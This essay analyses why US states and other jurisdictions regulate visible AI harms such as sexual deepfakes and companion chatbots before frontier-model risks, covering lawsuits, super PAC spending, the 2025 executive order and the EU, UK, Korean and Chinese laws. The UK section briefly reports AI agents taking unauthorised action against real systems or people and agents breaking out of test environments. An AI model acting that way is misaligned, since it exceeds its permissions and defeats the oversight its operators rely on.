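Conservative family groups give Republican legislators a reason to regulate AI companies even when the White House objects. In April 2026 the Institute for Family Studies defended state AI laws against the administration's plan to override them, citing the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. It accepted that a federal standard could be useful but preferred one that let states add stronger protections for children and consumers. The group reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they revealed a growing consensus among Americans, which is a large inference to draw only from what legislators passed.

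Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Most state attorneys general are themselves elected, and a lawsuit is even better than a bill for claiming credit, because one named official can start it without persuading a majority of colleagues. But a lawsuit requires a harm that has already occurred, or at least conduct that already breaks the law, which steers attorneys general towards chatbots too, whatever they think about larger risks.

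### Data centres as a local grievance

Data centres are a useful comparison because they are highly visible but have no equivalent of Setzer or Raine. Residents can see the building, may blame it for higher electricity bills, and know which council or legislature can stop it.

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). These votes are better evidence of what the public wants than a law or an opinion poll, although campaigners presumably chose places where they expected to win. Brennen reports that dozens of cities had already paused construction by July.

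State legislatures moved in the same direction. For about 15 years, most of their data centre laws had granted tax breaks. In 2026 they passed 28 data centre laws by July 1, one more than by the same date in 2025, but many of the new ones imposed controls. Republican-run Oklahoma required electricity companies to set rates that make large users pay the costs they create. Alabama set up a review of large electricity contracts, and Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks.

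Politicians can claim credit for supporting data centres or for opposing them, depending on public opinion. A politician could once announce a new data centre as investment in the district, but when residents began to associate the buildings with rising bills, opposing one became popular. Officials' incentives therefore depend on which effects voters notice, and visible benefits can encourage subsidies just as visible harms encourage regulation.

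Data centres do not fit this explanation perfectly. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new ones, but the governor vetoed it. Federal policy also made the subject safer for states to act on, because President Trump's December 2025 order listed data centre infrastructure and child safety among the areas where federal law should leave state rules alone. And complaints about data centres are mostly about utility bills, water and pollution, so a legislator can address them without taking a view on what AI models might do.

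### What officials themselves think about AI risk

Legislators might neglect catastrophic risk because they think acting on it would win them no votes or because they do not believe the risk is real. The available surveys of officials are too old to determine which explanation is correct.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022. Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. The parties disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators took part, and those who did are probably more interested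 in AI than their colleagues.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey of county, city and township officials, who do not write state laws. They questioned 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. If its release caused the change, officials became more willing to regulate once they could see the technology itself, even without a well-known victim.

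Across both years, most officials expected harms between 2025 and 2050, including more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which would lead them to favour subjects where they can rely on an existing law or a familiar kind of harm.

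States have tried to fill that gap by setting up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports that 18 states had published by then. The reports gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they tended to cover briefly and in general terms. They would give a legislator little help in writing a law to prevent catastrophe.

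Idaho legislators acted despite such doubts in 2019, when they considered a bill on software that courts use to help decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called such bias "a theoretical potential problem" and said the unfairness of cash bail was real. As Jacobson and colleagues recount, the sponsor then dropped the requirement but kept a rule that opened the software's workings to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Members who disagreed about whether the harm existed could still agree on disclosure. California similarly turned to disclosure when it replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53.

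## Could cost, lobbying or legal powers explain the pattern instead?

Legislators could favour laws on deepfakes and chatbots for reasons that have little to do with how easily people picture the harm. Four of these reasons are plausible enough to test:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Low cost to industry | States pass laws that require little of companies, whatever the harm |
| Organised opposition | Bills fail when well-funded groups fight them and pass when nobody does |
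| Legal powers | States act on crime, consumer protection and their own agencies, and leave other subjects to Congress |
| Federal pressure | States avoid subjects the president threatens to challenge and turn to those he leaves alone |

Sexual deepfakes are a poor test because salience and three of these explanations all predict that legislatures will act. The victims are known, but a ban also costs AI companies little, has no organised lobby against it and fits easily into state criminal law. Subjects on which the explanations predict different outcomes are better tests.

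### Algorithmic discrimination

Brennen and colleagues found that every bill proposing broad rules against biased hiring and lending software failed in 2025. If legislators simply put present harms before future ones, some of these bills should have passed.

Some bills came close to becoming law. According to IAPP, both chambers in Virginia passed a bill similar to Colorado's 2024 law, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's Senate passed a more ambitious bill, but the House never voted on it.

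Legislators probably proposed fewer frontier bills than broad discrimination bills that year, but two frontier bills became law and none of the discrimination bills did. Opposition is a natural explanation for bills that fail late, while a lack of attention would better explain why legislators proposed so few frontier bills.

Such a law can be delayed and challenged in court even after it passes, as Colorado's was. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the 2024 act was "pretty aggressive". Attempts to amend it failed in both the regular session and a special session in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and legislators postponed it until June 2026 instead. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The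 state's attorney general then said he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

The governor signed a replacement law on May 14. It takes effect in January 2027 and removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC adds that companies will no longer have to run risk management programmes, assess their systems' impact or report to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when they have used such software to make an important decision about them.

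The lawsuits may have sped up this retreat, but they did not start it. Legislators were already trying to soften the act in 2025. A task force the governor convened spent six months on the new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, so its work began well before xAI sued.

The failure of these bills is evidence against the legal powers explanation, because states already regulate hiring and insurance, and Colorado had separately banned insurers from using discriminatory algorithms. Cost and opposition explain the failure better, since a broad law affects every employer or lender that uses such software, and many of them could oppose it. But low salience would also explain it, because most victims never learn that an algorithm treated them unfairly. The discrimination bills therefore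 show that a harm can already be happening and still not lead to laws, but they don't show which of the remaining explanations is right.

### Costly chatbot laws that passed anyway

About four in five of the state AI laws passed in 2025 put no specific duties on AI companies, so low cost could explain why many of them passed. Companion chatbot laws are the clearest exception. California's SB 243 imposes new duties on operators and exposes them to lawsuits, and Brennen found that most of the 14 chatbot laws passed in early 2026 built on it and on New York's law.

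Companies did limit the cost. MultiState notes that SB 243 exempts customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. In other cases too, a cheaper version survived where a stricter one did not:

| Subject | Stricter version | Version that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in California | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, mainly disclosure |
| Children's chatbots in California | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | SB 243, mainly warnings and safety protocols |
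| Algorithmic discrimination in Colorado | The 2024 act, replaced before it took effect | The 2026 act, mainly notices |

Cost therefore explains the content of these laws better than it explains which harms they address. The same pressure weakened three laws, one on a catastrophic harm, one on a visible harm and one on a hidden harm.

Adam's Law reversed that pattern in September 2026 by making California's chatbot rules much stricter, with OpenAI's support. Bereaved parents are suing OpenAI, so it has reasons to accept a law it would once have fought, including the damage that further opposition would do to its reputation. If that is why it supported the law, weak opposition was partly a result of salience, and treating the two as separate causes would attribute to lobbying an effect that began with a visible death.

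### What states are used to regulating

Insurance is the best case for the legal powers explanation. In the first half of 2026, states passed at least six new laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-run Iowa and Democratic-run Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska also passed new laws limiting software that changes prices from one customer or moment to the next. Brennen connects this activity to the states' long history of consumer protection.

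These laws put duties on companies, and the harms they address are only partly visible. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that recent state bills often concern situations where Americans deal with AI without knowing it. Salience does not readily explain those bills. Existing legal powers may explain them better, because a legislature that already oversees insurers can add a rule about software as routine business.

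Legal powers explain less about frontier models. A state has a weaker claim to regulate a model used across the country than to regulate an insurer that sells policies to its residents. This could discourage legislators, but California, New York and Illinois acted anyway. Having power over a subject doesn't give legislators a reason to use it. States had power over intimate images for decades, and what changed was the technology and the number of victims.

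### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after an attempt to pass a moratorium on state AI laws had failed in the Senate. A president cannot simply cancel a state law. According to the text in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he instead told federal officials to put pressure on the states:

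- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
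- White House advisers would draft a federal statute to override state laws that conflicted with the president's policy.

The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that make AI models change truthful outputs and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. Frontier safety laws work mainly through compulsory disclosure, so they were more likely to be listed than a ban on sexual deepfakes. The order singled out only one state AI law, Colorado's discrimination law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

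The order said that the draft statute should not override state laws on child safety, most rules on data centre infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft statute, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still list one. But ABC News reported that the White House also said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, so state legislators had good reason to think laws on those subjects were less likely to be challenged.

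The administration has used its new powers sparingly. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the Colorado case as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law, which is wrong if joining a company's lawsuit, as the government did in Colorado, counts as going to court.

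### Did the order steer legislation in 2026?

Brennen thinks it may have. In the first half of 2026, states shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and legislators from the two parties worked on more of the same subjects than before. But the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed (32% in 2025 and 31% in 2026), so the parties were mostly passing similar laws in different states rather than writing them together.

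Brennen also says that child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention without the order. His own centre's annual report supports this. He and his colleagues wrote it after a draft of the order had become known but before Trump signed it. They expected more bills on AI's risks to children in 2026, because legislators wanted material for election speeches, but were less sure that the bills would pass.

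The exemptions also only partly match the shift. If they had steered legislators, laws on state governments' own use of AI should have become more common too, but Brennen does not list that subject among those that grew. Consumer protection did grow, even though the order does not exempt it and legislators had only the White House's assurance to rely on.

The order applied to every state from the same day, so there are no unaffected states for comparison. The next best test is whether the states with the most to lose held back. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. The gap would close if two more Republican states passed one. States without a new AI law had been allotted more broadband money on average ($921 million) than states with one ($742 million), as we would expect if the threat to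 funding had deterred them. But Brennen calculated that a single new law in California would reverse this difference, and California has since passed several.

Federal pressure can also encourage states to legislate. Brennen and colleagues concluded that the 2025 push for a moratorium seems to have prompted several Democratic-run states to attempt strong AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois frontier bill, dismissed the order in 2026, saying "we're pretty independent".

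Trump's order cannot explain the original imbalance, because states passed nearly all of 2025's deepfake laws before he signed it. At most, it reinforced a preference legislators already had.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

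| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million; significant backing from Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier law | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

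AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, slightly less than the total of Stan's figures. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

This race is the best evidence that sponsoring a frontier law can attract organised opposition. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that one of the industry networks' aims is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. But Bores's allies spent almost twice as much as his opponents, and the winner took a similar position on safety. A state legislator could see the race as a warning, or could conclude that a frontier bill attracts wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents.

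The networks became more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta also took back $25 million of a $65 million election fund.

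White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how super PACs can inflate their success rates by backing safe candidates. The main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. Much of the money they spent, however, came from crypto.

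Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. The finding means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, because Republicans generally leaned towards supporting data centres.

Election spending came too late to explain the pattern of state laws. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after most legislatures had finished for the year, and concentrated on Congress. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI groups were also entering some state races by August 2026, so their money could influence later sessions. Ordinary lobbying in state capitols is a more plausible explanation for the earlier laws. It helped remove audits from SB 53 and, according to Common Sense Media, led to the veto of AB 1064.

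Companies do not consistently support one kind of bill and oppose the other. OpenAI backed Adam's Law, and Google supported several narrower chatbot bills. The industry's donors are openly divided on frontier models. Anthropic backs the network that wants tighter rules, and OpenAI's president backs its rival. This split should make frontier bills easier to pass than bills the whole industry resists.

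### Which states adopt AI laws

Political scientists have studied which states pass AI laws, though not why states choose one harm over another. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year varied with its economy, politics and neighbours:

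- States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt AI laws, and so were all states in years of higher inflation.
- States with larger economies and those under full Democratic control were more likely to, but the evidence for both was weak.
- Adoption by a neighbouring state, or by one with similar politics, made no clear difference.

Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators fear looking inattentive to jobs if they take up AI when unemployment is high, but the study did not test this. Their inflation measure is also the same for every state, so it could reflect anything else that changed from year to year.

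The researchers then analysed over 1,700 votes that individual legislators cast on AI bills. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support consumer protection bills, which included bans on discrimination. The parties did not differ clearly on bills that promoted the AI industry. Even so, a Republican had an estimated 84% chance of voting for a consumer protection bill, since most bills that reach a final vote pass.

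Party may therefore be a fifth explanation. A subject needs Republican support to spread to most states, and algorithmic discrimination became much less likely to get it as the Trump administration campaigned against diversity programmes. Brennen and colleagues think this campaign partly explains the retreat from discrimination bills. It did not hold back bills on companion chatbots. The three frontier laws came from large states under Democratic control, as the weaker findings would predict, but legislators in both parties voted for them.

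The study ends before ChatGPT's release and does not measure lobbying, news coverage or the visibility of harms, so it cannot test salience against the other explanations. Its finding about neighbouring states may also be out of date. The six chatbot bills that resembled Oregon's in 2026 came from states as far apart as Hawaii and Georgia, which suggests that companies and advocates now spread bill texts between states that do not border each other.

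### How much is left for salience?

The table shows whether each explanation accounts for what happened to six kinds of bill. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Subject and outcome | Low cost | Weak opposition | Legal powers | Federal pressure | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes: laws in nearly every state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government use of AI: about one in seven of 2025's AI laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
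| Health insurers' use of AI: at least six laws in early 2026 | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Partly |
| Broad discrimination rules: none passed in 2025, one cut back in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Companion chatbots: 14 laws in early 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Frontier safety: three laws | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Low cost and salience each explain most of the outcomes, including some that the other does not. Legislators regulated government use of AI, even though there was no well-known victim, because doing so cost companies little. They regulated chatbots after two widely reported deaths, even though this imposed some cost on companies.

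Deepfakes and government use together accounted for about 60% of the AI laws that states passed in 2025. Low cost is enough to explain why those bills passed, but not why legislators wrote about 300 bills on deepfakes when they could have written low-cost bills on many other subjects. Salience and the growing number of victims better explain that choice.

Salience is strongest as an explanation for the chatbot laws, where it may also have changed what companies were willing to accept. Its role is harder to assess for frontier models. Few legislators introduced bills on them, which could be because the danger rarely came to mind, because they expected companies to fight, or because they thought Congress should act.

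## Do other countries legislate in the same order?

Other countries can help show whether the American pattern comes from American institutions, because a national parliament, unlike an American state, cannot leave frontier models to a higher legislature. The UK has laws on visible harms but none on frontier models. South Korea passed a law of each kind within three months. In the European Union, duties on the most capable models took effect a year before the rules on deepfakes and chatbots. China, which has no competitive elections, has binding rules on AI-generated content and mostly guidance on catastrophic risk.

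| | Visible harms | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Labels on deepfakes and disclosure by chatbots (August 2026); ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse images (December 2026) | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Offence of sharing sexual deepfakes (2024); offences on tools that make them (act of April 2026) | No law; government promised one in July 2024 |
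| South Korea | Offence of making sexual deepfakes to distribute (2020), widened in 2024 | Safety duties since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| China | Rules on synthetic media (2023) and labelling (2025); draft rules on humanlike chatbots (December 2025) | Assessment before release since 2023, mainly of content; non-binding guidance on catastrophe |

### How frontier models got into the EU's AI Act

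The EU also began with the harms it could already see. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws, which the elected Parliament and the Council, representing national governments, then amend and adopt. The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by what people used them for. Software for hiring or welfare decisions faced strict rules, while chatbots and deepfakes faced light transparency requirements, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023). Linklaters' *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* points out that the draft contained nothing specific on general-purpose AI.

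Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes how that changed:

1. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and other groups told the Commission about the gap.
2. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took this further in 2022.
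3. In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, the Council agreed that providers of such systems should have some obligations.
4. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate tiers of duties for the underlying models.
5. In December 2023 negotiators combined the two positions and put the strictest duties on models with "systemic risk".

The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act*.

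Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these provisions, so he has reason to stress the early warnings, but the dates support him. He thinks ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore", although it did not create the proposal. The Council's announcement of the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), referred to models that could cause systemic risk "in the future". No victim was involved, but a striking new technology seems to have had the same effect that a striking injury had on American chatbot laws.

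The act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must:

- notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack.

The EU's category of systemic risk is broader than California's category of catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

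Penalties are higher too. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission's AI Office still prefers to talk to companies first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The EU acted early and has, on paper, the strongest frontier law of any democracy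 covered here, but so far the law has led to more dialogue than enforcement.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the act, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treated different harms very differently:

- It postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which include hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.
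- It kept the duties on models with systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had already noted, while the delay was under negotiation, that it would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.
- It banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026.
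- It gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises.

The new ban applies further up the supply chain than most American deepfake laws. A company may not offer a system intended for such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably produces them without much technical effort. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called the ban "one of our key demands", according to Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU*.

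EU lawmakers gave priority to a visible harm and postponed protection against one that victims seldom notice. Something similar happened in the United States, where Colorado cut back its law on algorithmic discrimination while states kept passing laws on sexual deepfakes and chatbots. Officially, the EU delayed because technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance was costing more than expected. A ban on one kind of image is also far simpler to administer than a system for auditing hiring software, so practicality and visibility both favor acting on the image first.

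### The United Kingdom's missing bill

The UK Parliament has legislated repeatedly on sexual deepfakes. Sharing one without consent has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024, under the Online Safety Act 2023, and a 2025 act made creating one an offence. The Crime and Policing Act followed on April 29, 2026. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), it criminalises "nudification" tools and requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a notification and stop people uploading them again. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) adds that individuals can be criminally liable if a company fails to meet the removal duty.

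Under the same act, making, possessing or supplying software built or adapted to produce child abuse images is punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence applies even if nobody has yet used the software to make an image. Legislators can evidently act before a particular injury occurs when they already understand the harm.

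Efforts to regulate frontier models have gone differently. In July 2024 the new Labour government used the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, to promise requirements for developers of the most powerful models. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* (Deniston, Edwards and Bond) pointed out that the government would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The May 2026 speech contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reported. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that still could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

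The UK had nevertheless created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests models, tries to break their safeguards, and measures how much the models would help someone do harm. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that it has no statutory mandate. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot make them fix the problems it finds. Ministers set it up without passing a law, so a count of statutes would miss the UK's most serious work on catastrophic risk.

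The institute's tests have increased the pressure for a statute. In July 2026 it recorded, across ten test runs, 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. On November 18 a cross-party committee of MPs cited agents that had broken out of test environments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity and a legal right of access to models. The government had announced its own measures in October. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) describes them as tweaks to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, which is much less than the bill promised in 2024.

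### South Korea passed both within three months

In August 2024 South Koreans learned of Telegram chat rooms in which users shared sexual deepfakes of pupils, teachers and other women they knew. Making such images to distribute them was already a crime. On September 26 the National Assembly also made it a crime to possess or watch them, punishable by up to three years in prison, and raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven. This took about a month, compared with 17 months in New Jersey after the Westfield case. South Korea is a clear example of a scandal leading quickly to a law, though legislators again had an existing offence to amend.

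South Korea's AI Basic Act passed on December 26, 2024, and took effect on January 22, 2026. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry. It sets rules on transparency and "high-impact" uses, and safety requirements for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Operators of those systems may have to produce a risk management plan, take measures to protect users, and report on these steps, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

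Officials called these duties a world first, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. They were at most the first imposed by a single country, because the EU's duties had already applied for nearly six months and California's for three weeks. The Korean duties are also milder. Schwab and colleagues found that the act names no catastrophic danger, such as weapons or loss of control, and Yoo (2026) reported that the government would delay investigations and fines for at least a year.

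We can't conclude much from which law came first, because Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before the Telegram scandal. The deepfake law passed sooner but did not displace that work.

### China without voters

Chinese regulators acted on synthetic media before most American states did. Rules in force since January 2023 require providers to label convincing fakes and to tell users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice. Since September 2025, providers and platforms have had to label AI-generated content more generally. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate people, including reminders to take breaks and intervention when a user mentions suicide. The proposed rules closely resemble the American chatbot laws.

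Since August 2023, China has also required companies offering public generative AI services that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment. This is a stronger check before release than any American state imposes, but it mainly tests for things other than catastrophic risk. Providers must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mostly target content and security rather than catastrophe.

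China deals with catastrophic risk mainly through plans and guidance:

- Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.
- A government-backed framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but does not bind companies.
- Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release.

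An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added binding language on monitoring AI risks, though only in general terms.

China's government, which does not face competitive elections, has also put its firmest rules on harms people can see. This counts against the idea that the pattern requires pressure from voters. But Chinese officials have their own reason to control what people see and read, and would probably regulate synthetic media even if it had no victims, so their rules may have a different cause from similar ones in democracies.

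### A wider sample

Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK and South Korea but not the United States or China. Of these, only the EU and South Korea had binding rules in force as of July 2026 that required model providers across the economy to assess risks.

The study found 127 prohibitions, many of them in guidance or unpassed bills. Ninety forbade a use of AI, 24 forbade a capability and 13 forbade an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Only one prohibition concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyberattacks. Some rules on those subjects may be in national security law, which the study left out.

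The American tilt toward visible harms is therefore common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found the most prohibitions where existing criminal law or online safety law could accommodate them, which supports the explanation that legislators extend existing statutes. The study did not measure public attention, so it cannot show how much that attention contributes.

### Which institutions go with earlier action

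Four cases cannot establish what causes a legislature to act early. They differ in too many ways, and they are not independent, since governments copy one another. Chile's current AI bill, for example, closely follows the EU's act. The four cases can still rule out sweeping claims. The British record shows that a legislature can address visible harms first without American federalism or campaign money, and the European record shows that a democracy can regulate frontier models before any disaster.

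| | Executive drafts most major laws | Strong party discipline | One broad AI law | Binding frontier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | One-party state | No | Partly |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Party discipline and a government that drafts its own bills might help a country legislate on catastrophic harms, because ministers can take up a subject that wins no votes and rely on their members to pass it. But ministers who control the agenda can just as easily keep a bill off it. In the UK, which has both features, Labour won a large majority in 2024, yet its frontier AI bill never appeared.

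Frontier rules have a better record of passing as part of a broad bill. In the United States, most of the gap between the number of deepfake laws and frontier laws arose because legislators introduced so few frontier bills. European supporters of frontier rules did not have to get a bill introduced, because the AI Act was already moving for other reasons. Its long passage through several institutions gave them time to add frontier rules to it. A narrow bill on sexual deepfakes would not have given them that opportunity.

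However, legislatures don't need a broad bill to regulate frontier AI, and introducing one doesn't ensure that it passes. Three American states passed standalone frontier laws, while broad bills with duties for model providers are still pending in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to pass in its present form. Broader bills also give more groups a reason to object.

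The EU may also find strict rules easier because they fall mostly on foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues estimate that no developer based in the EU has trained a model above California's threshold. But they say the same of the UK, which still has no frontier law.

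## Is it a mistake to legislate on visible harms first?

Many legislatures act on visible harms before catastrophic risks, but this order is a bias only if it departs from some standard of how much attention each risk deserves. People who argue about it usually rely on one of four standards, often without naming it:

| Standard | What a legislature should put first | What this tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
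| Expected loss | The harm with the largest product of size and probability | Depends on the probability of a catastrophe |
| Irreversibility | Harm that society could not recover from | Laws on catastrophic risk |
| Strength of evidence | Harm that people have documented | Laws on visible harms |
| What a law can achieve now | Harm that a statute could soon reduce at a reasonable cost | Usually laws on visible harms |

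Visible harms can be irreversible too. A teenager's suicide is permanent, and the victim of a sexual deepfake may never remove every copy. But a legislature that acts too late for one victim can still protect the next, whereas a large catastrophe may leave no second chance, as Wiener argued.

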